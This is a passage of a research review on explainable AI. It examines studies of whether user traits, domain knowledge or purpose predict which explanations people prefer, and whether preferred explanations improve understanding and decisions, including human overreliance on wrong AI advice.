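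Explanations made students trust the hints more and find them more helpful, but had no clear effect on learning. From the pre-test to the post-test, students who read explanations made 49% of the improvement possible, compared with 45% for the group without explanations.

The researchers had also measured eleven characteristics, including reading ability, memory and personality. Students with a high need for cognition, meaning they enjoy effortful thinking, spent longer on the explanations. Less conscientious students tended to learn more with explanations, while more conscientious students tended to learn less. Strong readers found the hints less confusing with explanations, while weaker readers found them more confusing. Supporters of adaptation predict this pattern. The average effect was close to zero, seemingly because explanations helped some students and harmed others.

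But the result for conscientiousness could easily be a coincidence. Conati and colleagues tested the eleven characteristics one at a time for an influence on how explanations affected learning. Even if none had an influence, there would be a 43% chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% significance test, assuming the tests were independent. Conscientiousness passed with a p-value of 0.035, and the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes but not for the number of characteristics.

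Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024) followed up on these findings in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*. They recruited 39 students who scored low on both need for cognition and conscientiousness. Based on the earlier results, these students would benefit from explanations but tend to ignore them. For 23 of them, the first page of the explanation opened automatically with each hint, and a message encouraged them to keep reading if they tried to close it within 27 seconds. The other 16 had to click a button to see any explanation, as in the original version.

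| | Automatic explanations | Explanations on request |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent on explanations per hint | 34.1 seconds | 6.6 seconds |
| Share of possible improvement achieved | 70% | 20% |

Students with the automatic version also said they understood the hints better, though they tended to find the explanations more distracting and confusing. The message about closing too soon contributed little, since seven of the ten students who saw it closed the explanation anyway, so most of the effect probably came from showing the page automatically. In the other group, nine students never opened an explanation, and three of them had not noticed the button.

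The difference in learning is nearly three standard deviations, so large that somebody should repeat the study before designers rely on it. The study also can't show that the benefit depended on personality, because everyone in it had the same two traits. If students with a high need for cognition would have gained just as much from the automatic page, the software needed a better default for everybody. Bahel and colleagues also selected the students and set their version by hand, so they tested the result of a personalisation decision and not a system that could make one. They know of only two earlier tests of explanations adapted to individual traits. In one, a tutoring system gave different one-sentence reasons to students who wanted to learn and to students who wanted to finish quickly, and this improved learning.

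In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) used software to decide what kind of AI help to give. They first recorded 142 people choosing exercises for others with four kinds of help, which varied at random. One kind showed an explanation without a recommendation, and another showed advice only on request. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to these records to work out which help tended to lead to the best result, given the person's need for cognition and the AI's uncertainty about the case.

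In two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, those who received help chosen for accuracy made better decisions than those who received any other kind of support, whether their need for cognition was high or low. People learned more from help chosen to improve their skills than from help chosen for accuracy, but only in the first experiment and only if they had a low need for cognition. The software adapted to the AI's uncertainty as well as to personality, so we can't attribute the gain in accuracy to personality alone.

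Buçinca and colleagues also noticed that people with a low need for cognition rarely asked for help that was available only on request. Most of the students in Bahel and colleagues' second group behaved the same way. An interface with many explanation types has the same weakness if users must open the explanations themselves.

### Do personal traits matter at all?

The main objection to adaptation is that ordinary users may not differ enough to justify it. Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, ask whether research on personalised explanations is heading down a "rabbit hole". They recruited 149 people aged 18 to 67 through Prolific, a website for recruiting paid research participants. Participants imagined they worked for a social media company whose AI labelled comments as toxic or non-toxic. They had 20 minutes to check as many of 100 comments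 as they could.

For each comment, the screen highlighted the ten words that had counted most, and a bar chart showed their weights, which were feature attributions calculated by LIME. Participants could change a label, adjust a word's weight or add words that the AI had missed. Afterwards, they rated their trust in the system and their understanding of it, then took a test of their actual understanding, marked out of 15.

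Nimmo and colleagues found almost no links between these results and the eight characteristics they examined: age, gender, experience with AI and the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). No characteristic predicted how actively people used the explanations, and the statistical models predicted trust and perceived understanding poorly or not at all. Only age and openness were related to actual understanding, with older and more open people tending to score lower. Somebody 30 years older scored about 1.7 points lower on average. Together, age and the five personality traits accounted for about 11% of the variation in test scores.

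Even the result for openness is doubtful. Nimmo and colleagues used a ten-question personality test that is known to measure openness less well than the other traits. They were surprised that more open people seemed to trust the system less, and suspect that the test was measuring something else. The remaining result is that older people scored lower, but a designer can't tell from that what to show them instead.

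They conclude that lay users may be more alike than different, and that researchers should first study larger groups such as data scientists and regulators. This recommendation is close to the argument for separate audiences. They also doubt that people would fill in a long questionnaire to get a better explanation. It might be worth the effort for a system that someone uses regularly, but few explanation systems for lay users get regular use.

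This is a serious challenge to anyone who wants to select explanations by personality. But Nimmo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one type of explanation, which limits the conclusion more than the sample size does. Suppose two moderators each score 10 out of 15 with highlighted words. If they saw similar comments instead, one might score 13 and the other 7. These two people would look identical in a study that used only highlighted words, although they need different explanations. To find such differences, researchers have to show people at least two types of explanation and check whether a trait changes which one works better.

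The same reasoning applies to the effect of age. If older people would have scored lower with every type of explanation, their age is no reason to give them a different one.

The study also provides little evidence about the effect of AI experience, because hardly anyone had much. Participants' ratings of their own experience, on a scale from 0 to 10, ranged from 1 to 6 and averaged 3.15. The study could not have detected an effect that appears only among people who know a lot about AI. Need for cognition, which predicted attention in the tutoring study, was not among the eight characteristics, though Nimmo and colleagues call it promising.

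### The same sentences in a personal order

A system can learn about its users from samples of their writing instead of questionnaires. In *Learning from How Users Interpret* (Munduku and Negre, 2026), 122 participants each read descriptions of four things, such as a mobile phone plan and a cleaning service, and wrote down how they interpreted each one. Every description contained the same six kinds of fact, including price, access and availability. Software estimated which kinds each person tended to emphasise and which they tended to mention together.

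A few days or weeks later, the participants read recommendations for a film, an exhibition, a cooking workshop and a concert. Each came with a six-sentence explanation, and only the order of the sentences changed. One explanation began with the facts that the participant usually emphasised. Another followed a different participant's profile, a third followed the average of everyone else's, and a small language model chose the order for the fourth after seeing the participant's own profile. The text then disappeared, and participants answered two questions about it.

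| Source of the order | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The participant's own profile | 86.5% |
| Another participant's profile | 66.0% |
| Everyone else's average profile | 63.9% |
| Language model using the participant's own profile | 73.0% |

This is the best evidence so far that individual differences matter. The first two conditions used the same sentences and the same method of ordering them, and differed only in whose profile they used. Bahel and colleagues' study had no such comparison. The average profile also helped no more than a stranger's did, as we would expect if averages hide what individuals need.

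The order had no detectable effect on whether people accepted the recommendations. This is reassuring because in earlier experiments by Tintarev and Masthoff, cited by Munduku and Negre, personalised explanations made people more satisfied but worse at choosing.

The result is far from showing that a bank should choose between counterfactuals and attributions for each applicant. All the explanations contained the same kind of information, and the test partly measured recall because participants answered from memory. For the concert, the language model's order did slightly better than the participant's own profile. The model was small by current standards, so a newer one might order the sentences better.

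Collecting the profile also takes work. The refused applicant may deal with the bank only once every few years, and she is unlikely to write four short essays before finding out why it turned her down. Adaptation makes more sense for a loan officer who reviews applications every day and could supply enough information through ordinary work. Reordering the explanations is also safer than showing only one. If the system wrongly predicts that an officer wants similar examples, the officer can still find the attributions further down the screen.

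## What predicts a preference: knowledge of AI, knowledge of the subject, or purpose

A system could guess which explanation a loan officer wants from what she knows about AI, what she knows about lending, or what she is trying to do at that moment. If her knowledge of AI determines her preference, the bank can ask her one question when she joins and leave her screen unchanged after that, but if her purpose determines it, the bank will have to keep asking because her purpose can change.

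The three accounts make different predictions about who will agree with whom:

| Comparison | If AI background decides | If domain knowledge decides | If purpose decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer and a loan officer, both refused a mortgage | Different choices | Different choices | Same choice |
| A loan officer at work, and the same officer when refused a mortgage | Same choice | Same choice | Different choices |
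| Two loan officers checking the same refusal, one of them trained in AI | Different choices | Same choice | Same choice |

The factors can also work through one another, since AI training may give someone a purpose, such as repairing the model.

Most studies deliberately vary only one of the three factors. The robot experiment varied AI training, and the EUCA interviews varied goals. A small study of birdwatchers comes closer to separating AI background from domain knowledge.

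### Twenty users of a bird app

Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Help Me Help the AI*, interviewed 20 users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photos and sound recordings. The video interviews took place in July and August 2022 and lasted about an hour each. The researchers chose people whose knowledge of birds ranged from none to that of an ornithologist, and whose AI background ranged from none to daily work in the field.

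Each participant saw three real identifications from the app. One was correct, one was a mistake that an experienced birder might make, and one was a mistake that no person would make. The researchers showed four explanations of each:

- a heatmap of the areas that counted;
- similar photos from the training data;
- a list of named traits, such as "long beak", with a number for how much each counted (a concept-based explanation);
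- boxes around parts of the photo, each matched to a typical part of that species (a prototype).

They drew these explanations themselves, because they had no access to Merlin's model, and told participants so.

Fourteen of the 20 participants named prototypes as their favourite. The table shows how many did so in each combination of AI background and bird knowledge.

| | Low AI background | Medium AI background | High AI background | Total |
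|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low bird knowledge | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 4 of 7 |
| Medium bird knowledge | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 5 of 6 |
| High bird knowledge | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 5 of 7 |
| Total | 6 of 7 | 5 of 8 | 3 of 5 | 14 of 20 |

Prototypes were somewhat more popular among people with little AI background, but most of the gap would disappear if one person had chosen differently. Preferences showed no clear pattern by bird knowledge either. People at every level liked prototypes for similar reasons: birders identify a bird by its parts and teach one another that way, and the boxes showed exactly where to look.

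Complaints about the heatmaps don't follow AI background either. Ten people found them too coarse, including three of the seven with low AI background, four of the eight in the middle and three of the five with high. "It's just highlighting the bird" was a common remark. Opinions of the similar photos were more closely related to AI background. Only one of the eight participants who called the photos uninformative had a low AI background, compared with three of the four who thought the photos would help them decide when to trust the app. These counts include only the participants the paper lists for each opinion, and some of the others may have agreed without saying so.

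Kim and colleagues conclude that people with little AI background found the numbers in the trait lists overwhelming, while those with a lot found every explanation intuitive. Their interviews support this only partly. Four people disliked the trait lists as overwhelming or unattractive, and one of them had a high AI background. Three of the five AI experts wanted clearer numbers, compared with four of the other 15 participants. One of the experts asked, "Like is 1.7 good?" A person can know how such systems work in general without knowing what scale a particular number is on.

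Bird knowledge affected the words people wanted more than the type of explanation they wanted. Four participants objected that traits such as "white body" were too general, and one suggested terms like "rump" and "wingbars" instead. None of the seven beginners made this complaint. An experienced birder and a beginner might therefore both want the trait list but need different versions of it.

AI background mattered most for curiosity about the system itself. Nearly everyone said they would like to know more about Merlin's data and methods, but most would not go to much trouble to find out. "I don't want to ruin the mystique," said one. Six people were more determined, including three of the five AI experts, two of whom would have contacted the developers. The other three had a medium AI background and a strong interest in birds. Interest in birds isn't the same as knowledge of them. One of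 those three had only recently taken up birding, and none of the five most knowledgeable birders without a high AI background was among the six.

All 20 participants wanted information they could use, such as when the app was reliable or how to take a photo it could identify. Eight asked for a confidence score before the researchers had shown them any explanations. These eight included five of the six people with medium bird knowledge but only three of the other 14. Perhaps people with medium knowledge know enough to doubt the app but not enough to overrule it, though six people are far too few to establish that.

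Participants also planned to use the explanations for different purposes. Fourteen wanted to learn to identify birds themselves, seven wanted to decide when to trust the app, and four wanted to give it better photos or recordings. Three, all AI experts, wanted to help the developers improve it. An AI background seems to have given some people an extra purpose, as it did for the students in the robot experiment who thought about repairs. Of the 14 who wanted to learn, 11 preferred prototypes, compared with three of the other six. This fits the idea that purpose predicts preference, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

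The study isn't a fair test of whether purpose predicts preference, because everyone used the same free app for the same basic task, and a wrong answer had only minor consequences for them. Kim and colleagues also didn't include counterfactuals, whose popularity in the EUCA interviews had depended heavily on the user's goal.

### The same people with different purposes

In *Influence of Context on Users' Views about Explanations for Decision-Tree Predictions* (2023), Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues tested purpose more directly by giving each participant three goals in turn. They asked 89 people, recruited online and nearly all in North America, to imagine being three different patients. An AI system had predicted each patient's risk of a coronary event, such as a heart attack. The participant's goal was to understand the AI's reasoning for one patient, to change a prediction of high risk for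 another, and to keep a prediction of low risk for the third.

Participants read a short explanation of each prediction and then chose at least three of six follow-up questions, one at a time. The table ranks the questions for each goal, where 1 is the question people tended to choose first.

| Follow-up question | Understand | Change the result | Keep the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would lead to a different result? | 1 | 1 | 2 |
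| What would leave the result the same? | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| What if one factor changed? | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Which factors does the AI use? | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Which factors does it not use? | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Why not the other result? | 3 | 4 | 6 |

The question of what would leave the result the same rose from last place to first when patients wanted to keep a good result. The request for a counterfactual ranked first or second for every goal, so a designer could reasonably offer a counterfactual to all these patients and use their goals to choose what to offer next.

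Maruf and colleagues also measured how much each person's choices overlapped from one goal to another. On a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), the averages were between 0.34 and 0.40. We can't tell whether this is low for a change of goal, because the experiment didn't test whether people also choose differently for two patients when the goal is the same.

A more serious problem is that each goal was always paired with the same patient, so the patient's age or habits could have prompted some of the questions. The patient with the low-risk prediction was also the only one whose result people wanted to keep, so the goal and the predicted risk changed together. The comparison between understanding and changing a result is more reliable, because both patients had high-risk predictions. Even in that comparison, the question about unused factors fell from second place to fifth.

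Participants' ratings suggest that the type of answer matters more for some goals than for others. When participants wanted to change the result, they rated the counterfactual 6.3 out of 7 for usefulness and the list of unused factors 5.1. When they wanted to understand the AI, they rated every type of answer between 5.8 and 6.3.

### Approved and refused applicants

An applicant's purpose usually depends on the lender's decision, which researchers can assign at random. Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021) did this with 960 people from Mechanical Turk in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*. Each person read about fictional loan applicants. Depending on the group, the loans were for laptops or homes, and the lender had approved them all or refused them all.

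For each customer, participants chose between a counterfactual and a ranked list of factors. One-sided lists contained only factors that had favoured the decision, while two-sided lists also included factors that had counted against it. The explanations also varied in length and detail, so Ramon and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how much each characteristic added to the log-odds of someone choosing an explanation. The table converts their estimates into the chance that an average participant would choose a list over a counterfactual if the two were otherwise alike.

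| Decision | One-sided list over counterfactual | Two-sided list over counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop loan approved | 72% | 86% |
| Mortgage approved | 80% | 83% |
| Laptop loan refused | 55% | 57% |
| Mortgage refused | 49% | 49% |

People clearly disliked counterfactuals after an approval, but after a refusal they had no significant preference for or against them.

Purpose is the obvious explanation, though participants never stated theirs. A refused applicant can use a counterfactual to plan her next application, whereas an approved one learns only how she might have failed. Ramon and colleagues suggest that people may instead simply prefer thinking about positive information, since a counterfactual describes success after a refusal but failure after an approval.

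Participants in the coronary experiment ranked the counterfactual question second even though the patient had received the good news that her risk was low. Knowing what would raise her risk can help her stay healthy, whereas an approved borrower already has her loan. Purpose explains both results, while a general dislike of negative information explains only the borrowers' result. The two experiments differed in many other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

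An earlier experiment by Ramon and colleagues, with 216 people, showed that the same person may want different amounts of detail in different situations. Everyone judged explanations of both targeted adverts and refused loans. For adverts, an average participant had an estimated 59% chance of choosing a broad description, such as "sports websites", over the names of particular sites. For loans, they had an estimated 66% chance of choosing the more specific explanation.

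*Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn and Alikhani, 2025) reports a 2022 survey of 698 people in the United States that covered a wider range of situations. Each person read one of six randomly assigned scenarios: a refused loan, a late arrival predicted by a driving app, a good or bad medical result, or a good or bad film recommendation. Everyone then ranked six written explanations.

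The complete explanation, which listed every factor without comparing the person with anyone else, ranked first for trust, usefulness, understanding, sufficiency and general preference. This was surprising because social science theories suggest that people prefer contrastive explanations, which compare what happened with an alternative. Short similar examples, which described another person with the same outcome, ranked last on all five measures.

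The exception was the refused loan, where people liked the counterfactual best, along with a comparison to someone who got the loan. For the late arrival, a comparison with the driver's usual journey did about as well as the complete explanation. For the bad medical result, a comparison with a patient who wasn't at risk did about as well.

These results show that the situation affects which explanation people prefer, but not which part of the situation is responsible, because the loan and film scenarios differed in subject, stakes and outcome. Some people also seem to have judged an explanation by the factors it named rather than by its type. In their written comments, 135 participants mentioned particular factors, and several who read about the loan were sure that income or employment must have been decisive. They could have approved of a counterfactual just because it named income.

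Ahn and Alikhani's participants liked counterfactuals for refused loans more than Ramon and colleagues' participants did, perhaps because the two studies compared counterfactuals with different alternatives. All six explanations in Ahn and Alikhani's later survey were short texts. Ramon and colleagues compared counterfactuals with ranked lists that also differed in their visual form and use of numbers, so participants who preferred a chart to a sentence could have appeared to prefer lists of factors to counterfactuals.

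### Outputs that people expected

A person's preference can change even when the task and purpose stay the same. Several EUCA participants wanted reasons only when a prediction surprised them, and two later studies examined the effect of surprise directly.

In Riveiro and Thill's *'That's (not) the output I expected!'* (2021), 181 people saw a system sort texts into categories. Some explanations gave the reasons for the chosen category, and others explained why the system chose it over another. (Riveiro and Thill call the second kind counterfactual, although it needn't name a change to the input.) They predicted that people would want plain reasons for expected outputs and comparisons for unexpected ones. Plain reasons suited expected outputs, as predicted, but neither kind of explanation was satisfactory for unexpected ones.

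Riveiro and Thill (2022), in *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, then asked people what explanations they would want to see. When the output matched their expectations, most wanted no explanation, and those who wanted one asked which features of the text had led to the output. People agreed much less about unexpected outputs. Those who answered a multiple-choice question had no clear favourite, while those who wrote their own answers slightly preferred an explanation of how the system worked internally.

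*The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems* points out that this sensitivity to the form of the question may explain some of the conflicting results between studies. Researchers have used cards, interviews, forced choices and rankings, so two experiments can produce different results even if their participants wanted the same things.

Addressing a surprise directly can help. In another experiment by Maruf and colleagues, 83 people judged predictions about either nursery admissions or customers leaving a phone company. Plain explanations gave the reasons for a prediction. The alternative first acknowledged what someone might have expected from the data, then explained why this case was different. People chose the alternative over the plain version 112 times to 45 for the nursery and 117 to 78 for the phone company, though in the phone company task they preferred it only when the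 prediction contradicted their own guess. Comparing the prediction with an expectation may have worked better here than in Riveiro and Thill's study because the comparison came with the reasons instead of replacing them.

Domain knowledge probably affects preferences by shaping what a user expects, which a simple comparison of experts and beginners would miss. An experienced officer can tell that a refusal is odd, while a new colleague may see nothing unusual and ask for no explanation. But most refusals won't surprise the experienced officer, so her preferences will vary from case to case. To adapt to her, a system would need to know what she had expected. Jönköping University's *How to Tailor Explanations from AI Systems to Users' Expectations* describes a project, led by Riveiro, to model such expectations and test the results with clinicians and teachers.

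### Urgency and personal taste

In *From Facts to Foils*, Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025) studied explanations of automatic devices in homes and offices. They showed 17 people six scenes in which a device did something puzzling, such as a speaker playing music nobody had asked for. For each scene, participants ranked a causal explanation (one that gave the reason), a counterfactual explanation and no explanation.

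The 102 rankings showed no clear overall preference. People tended to prefer causal explanations when they were in a hurry and counterfactuals when they wanted to change what the device was doing. They rated causal explanations 4.2 out of 5 for clarity of language, against 2.9 for counterfactuals, but rated the content of the two about equally. People may therefore have resisted counterfactuals partly because the sentences were awkward, which better wording could fix.

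These results agree with the purpose account, but the study is too small to be strong evidence for it. Trapp and colleagues recruited participants through personal contacts, and the 102 rankings came from only 17 people. Causal explanations did best in the first scenes, so people may have come to like counterfactuals as they got used to them. The paper also cites a locked door as a case where the counterfactual suggested a useful change, but nobody could act on the explanation it prints, which is that the door would be open if it were not before 8:30 in the morning.

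The participants had stable tastes as well. Before the first scene, Trapp and colleagues asked whether they generally preferred reasons or solutions. Those who preferred solutions chose counterfactuals more often, and those who preferred reasons chose causal explanations. Tastes also differed in Ahn and Alikhani's survey, where 17 people wrote that they liked being compared with typical or similar people and 14 wrote that they disliked being compared with others at all. A bank that chose explanations only by the applicant's purpose would therefore still give some applicants explanations they dislike.

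Thinking style seems to change the strength of a preference more than its direction. Ramon and colleagues gave participants the cognitive reflection test, three puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. For a refused mortgage, someone with an average score had a 79% chance of choosing specific details over broad descriptions. The chance was 89% for someone one standard deviation above average and 64% for someone one standard deviation below. A bank could give specific details to all three. The test also partly measures skill with numbers, and some regular survey-takers already know the answers.

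Ahn and Alikhani looked for links between explanation ratings and age, gender, education and decision-making style. More educated people found complete explanations easier to understand, but most of the reported links were weak, with standardised coefficients below 0.2 (1 would be a perfect association). The strongest predictor was how much an explanation had helped people understand the decision, which nearly amounts to people liking the explanations they found helpful.

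### How much each factor explains

Purpose has the strongest evidence as a predictor of which explanation type a person will choose. In the EUCA interviews and the coronary experiment, the same people's choices changed considerably when they were given different goals. The loan experiment adds evidence from random assignment, but it varied the decision, so participants' purposes have to be inferred. The smart-home study also suggests that purpose matters.

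AI background helps predict how much technical detail people want and, sometimes, what they want it for. There is less evidence that it changes which type of explanation they like best. Both groups in the robot experiment ranked the explanations in the same order, and most AI experts and most beginners in the bird study liked the same type. Nimmo and colleagues' study can't settle this because hardly any of its participants had much AI experience.

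Domain knowledge is the hardest of the three to judge because few studies have varied it. It affects the vocabulary people want and probably which outputs surprise them. Ahn and Alikhani report that people who felt less able to make sense of a decision found short similar examples more useful. This might be an effect of domain knowledge, but the link was weak, and how able people feel is not a reliable measure of what they know.

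This ranking may overstate the importance of purpose. Researchers can easily assign participants a goal, and they often choose very different ones, such as writing a report and improving one's own result, but they can't assign ten years of lending experience. Online samples also contain few experts, so studies have had less chance to detect an effect of knowledge. If researchers gave fifty loan officers and fifty applicants the same goal, they might find that domain knowledge matters a great deal.

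Artificial tasks are another weakness. *Explainable AI*, a set of lecture slides by Riveiro, summarises a review of 95 empirical studies that found a lack of experiments in realistic conditions. Of the studies described here, only the bird app interviews involved people who already used the system, and the explanations they saw were invented. People who imagine being refused a loan may want different explanations from people who have been refused one.

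A better experiment would vary all three factors within one task and offer every explanation type each time. Bird identification would suit it, because beginners and experts already use the same app. Researchers could recruit four groups, combining high or low knowledge of AI with high or low knowledge of birds, and give everyone three goals: deciding whether to trust an identification, learning to recognise the species, and getting a better result from the next photo. The photos paired with each goal would need to vary from person to person, to avoid the main flaw in the coronary experiment. Repeating one goal with a new photo would show how consistent people are when their purpose stays the same. The researchers should also ask people which bird they expect before revealing the app's answer.

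The experiment would need about 95 AI experts and 95 other people, or roughly 48 in each of the four groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if, for example, 60% of AI experts and 40% of the others chose prototypes. Testing whether AI background matters more for beginners than for expert birders would take about four times as many people. Comparing goals would take fewer, since everyone would try all three. Recruitment would probably be the hardest part. Kim and colleagues advertised in birding and conservation AI forums, and their final sample included only two people who knew a lot about both AI and birds.

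## Whether the explanations people prefer are the ones that help them

Even if a bank could predict from a loan officer's purpose exactly which explanation she would choose, a sceptic could still see no reason to design the bank's interface around that choice. If people don't tend to understand the model better or make better decisions with the explanations they like, their rankings are a poor guide to what an interface should offer, and giving every officer her favourite could make the bank's lending worse.

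The sceptic's most striking evidence is that people can be as satisfied with an empty explanation as with a useful one. A placebic explanation has the form of a reason but contains no information, such as a lender's "We refused your application because our assessment did not support approval." *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compared placebic explanations with actionable ones, which people could use to do better at their task. People performed better with the actionable explanations, while the placebic ones helped no more than having no explanation, yet people were equally satisfied with both. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) reports a similar result. People scored higher with actionable explanations, though not significantly higher than with no explanation, and the survey at the end found no significant differences in opinion. A team that had run only the survey could have concluded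 that empty explanations were as good as useful ones.

Someone who has seen only an empty explanation has nothing to compare it with, so these ratings are weaker evidence about preference than a ranking would be. In the driving study by Silva and colleagues, participants could compare types of explanation, but the type they liked best did not predict which type they drove best with.

### Reading too much into a clear explanation

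Even an accurate and readable explanation can leave people with false beliefs. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) tested 200 people in the United Kingdom, 79% of whom knew little or nothing about machine-learning algorithms. Participants saw predictions of whether someone had a high risk of a chronic disease, based on measurements such as glucose and body mass index. The models were simple enough for the researchers to guarantee that every explanation was correct, so any misunderstanding came from the reader.

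Each participant saw four explanations: a ranking of the features by their overall importance to the model, a chart of how one person's prediction changed as two features varied, a counterfactual, and the model itself, shown as a formula or a decision tree. For each explanation, they judged two statements, one that it settled and one that it left open, as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". For example, one open statement about the importance ranking was that a higher body mass index and insulin level would increase the predicted risk. The ranking shows how heavily the model uses those features but not whether they raise or lower the risk.

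On the settled statements, participants were right 85% of the time with the chart, 68% with the ranking, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model itself. They also rated the chart and the ranking as easier to understand than the other two. This counts against the sceptic, because the formats participants found easier were the ones they read more accurately.

Participants' opinions of an explanation did not show how much they had concluded from it without support. Four of the eight statements were open, meaning that the right answer was "cannot infer", yet the average participant chose that answer fewer than two times. Participants did best on the open statements with the counterfactual, but only 39% answered correctly, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the three answers. With the ranking and with the model itself, people who drew a false conclusion were more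 confident than those who correctly answered "cannot infer". Better-educated participants did somewhat better on both the open statements and the others.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easier to understand are also more misleading. Their results only partly support this. The counterfactual was hard to read, and people over-interpreted it less than the others. But the model itself was just as hard to read, and people over-interpreted it about as often as the two easy explanations. Each explanation also had a different open statement, and some statements may have been more tempting than others.

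Later work has found the same problem. In the 2026 credit test by Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, people who saw attributions with a brief note got only about 36% of the unanswerable questions right, as their scores imply. Designers can therefore use ratings to find explanations that people can't read, but they need a test to find out what else people think they have learned.

### Loan decisions with six kinds of help

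Understanding an explanation matters less to a loan officer than making the right decision. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) measured the decisions of 288 people recruited online, most of whom had little experience of approving loans. One group worked alone. Another saw an AI's recommendation, its confidence and its overall accuracy. The other four groups also saw either similar examples, feature attributions, a rule or counterfactuals. Everyone practised on eight cases with feedback, then decided eight more, of which the AI got about five right and three wrong.

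The table shows how many of the 240 people who saw the AI's advice followed it in each of the eight cases.

| AI's advice | AI's confidence | Share who followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | High | 90%, 85% |
| Right | Low | 71%, 56%, 44% |
| Wrong | High | 85%, 73% |
| Wrong | Low | 72% |

On average, people followed wrong advice 77% of the time and right advice just under 70% of the time. They made the correct decision in 52% of cases, but would have reached 62.5% by always following the AI. Some would have made the same mistakes without the AI, so these figures overstate how many people it misled. High confidence more than tripled the odds that someone would follow the advice, and 85% of people followed one of the confident mistakes. Interfaces that show only a confidence figure could therefore mislead people.

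Cau and Spano expected feature attributions to produce the most accurate decisions, but no explanation type improved accuracy significantly at their strict threshold of 0.01. Counterfactuals came closest (p = 0.015). In an exploratory analysis, people shown counterfactuals were better at telling right advice from wrong, and found the cases with right advice less demanding.

The benefit seems to have come from the cases where the AI was wrong. Counterfactuals raised the log-odds of a correct decision by 0.87 in those cases, but the effect was 0.84 smaller when the AI was right, leaving an increase of only 0.03. They therefore seem to have made little difference when the AI was right, although Cau and Spano suggest that they may sometimes confuse people then.

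Participants nevertheless rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than attributions. A bank that chose explanations by how clear its officers found them would have rejected the most promising type. Each group had only 48 people, so the result needs to be replicated before a bank relies on it.

The study also gives little support for choosing explanations by personality. People with a high need for cognition were no more accurate than the others and did not find the work easier. Both groups said they gave the most weight to the applicant's details, then to the explanation, and the least to the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy. But in the high-confidence cases, participants ranked the information about the AI above the explanation.

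Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested a newer kind of counterfactual that gives ranges instead of single values such as an income of 67 thousand. From an interval counterfactual, the refused applicant might learn that the lender would approve anyone like her with an income of 67 to 77 thousand and a debt ratio of 40 to 45.

The 236 participants, recruited through Mechanical Turk, estimated house prices. They saw either no explanation, SHAP attributions, ordinary counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. For the first 20 houses, they could see the AI's prediction and any explanation while making their estimates. For the next 20, they guessed both the true price and the AI's prediction before seeing either. For the last 30, they chose whether to estimate the price themselves or leave it to the AI.

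While the AI's prediction was in view, people with interval counterfactuals made significantly smaller errors than people with no explanation, by about 0.16 standard deviations. The differences for ordinary counterfactuals (0.12) and attributions (0.10) were not significant. Röber and colleagues describe the intervals as clearly superior, but 0.16 is too close to 0.12 to justify that, and the three explanation types did not differ significantly from one another.

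No group became better at predicting what the AI would say. People had apparently used the interval explanations to improve individual estimates without learning how the model worked, so even two objective measures can give different results. The interval group also delegated more of the last 30 estimates to the AI, as long as they could see all the facts about each house. Röber and colleagues treat this as trust. They kept the AI's accuracy constant, so the experiment can't show whether people would have trusted a worse model less.

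### How explanations make bad advice persuasive

An explanation gives people a reason to accept the AI's advice, and it can do this just as well when the advice is wrong. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people from Prolific to judge whether tutors had praised students effectively. Effective praise names something specific the student did and credits effort, not talent. GPT-4 also judged each case, and the researchers chose the cases so that it was right in 16 out of every 20.

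Everyone judged 20 cases under each of five conditions. Each pair of figures in the table gives the tutors' result first and the Prolific participants' result second.

| Help available | Correct judgments | Mistakes when the AI was wrong | Mistakes when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% / 71% | 52% / 54% | 25% / 22% |
| Verdict only | 70% / 74% | 66% / 76% | 21% / 13% |
| Verdict and written reason | 73% / 75% | 75% / 80% | 16% / 12% |
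| Verdict and highlighted words | 71% / 76% | 65% / 79% | 20% / 10% |
| All three | 73% / 77% | 72% / 84% | 16% / 8% |

As the first row shows, people got more than half of the AI's problem cases wrong without its help, so only part of the later figures is due to overreliance on the AI.

Written reasons made people accept more of the AI's verdicts, both right and wrong, while highlighted words had no significant effect on either. Neither kind of explanation made people's judgments significantly more accurate. Both increased the average time per case, from six or seven seconds with the verdict alone to between ten and thirteen. A study by He and colleagues found a similar danger with its GPT-4 chat.

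Whether a persuasive explanation helps overall depends on how often the AI is wrong. When tutors saw a written reason as well as the verdict, they made mistakes 9 percentage points more often on the 4 cases the AI got wrong, and 5 points less often on the 16 it got right. Over the 20 cases, that added about 0.4 mistakes and prevented 0.8, so the explanations helped slightly. If the AI had been wrong on 10 of the 20 cases and the tutors had reacted in the same way, the explanations would have made their judgments worse overall, adding 0.9 mistakes and preventing 0.5.

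Training helped the tutors little. They were no more accurate than the other group when they worked alone, and with the AI they rejected more of its bad advice but also more of its good advice. However, the tutors were only 22 on average, and everyone in the study had first taken a short lesson on effective praise, so the findings may not apply well to teachers with decades of experience.

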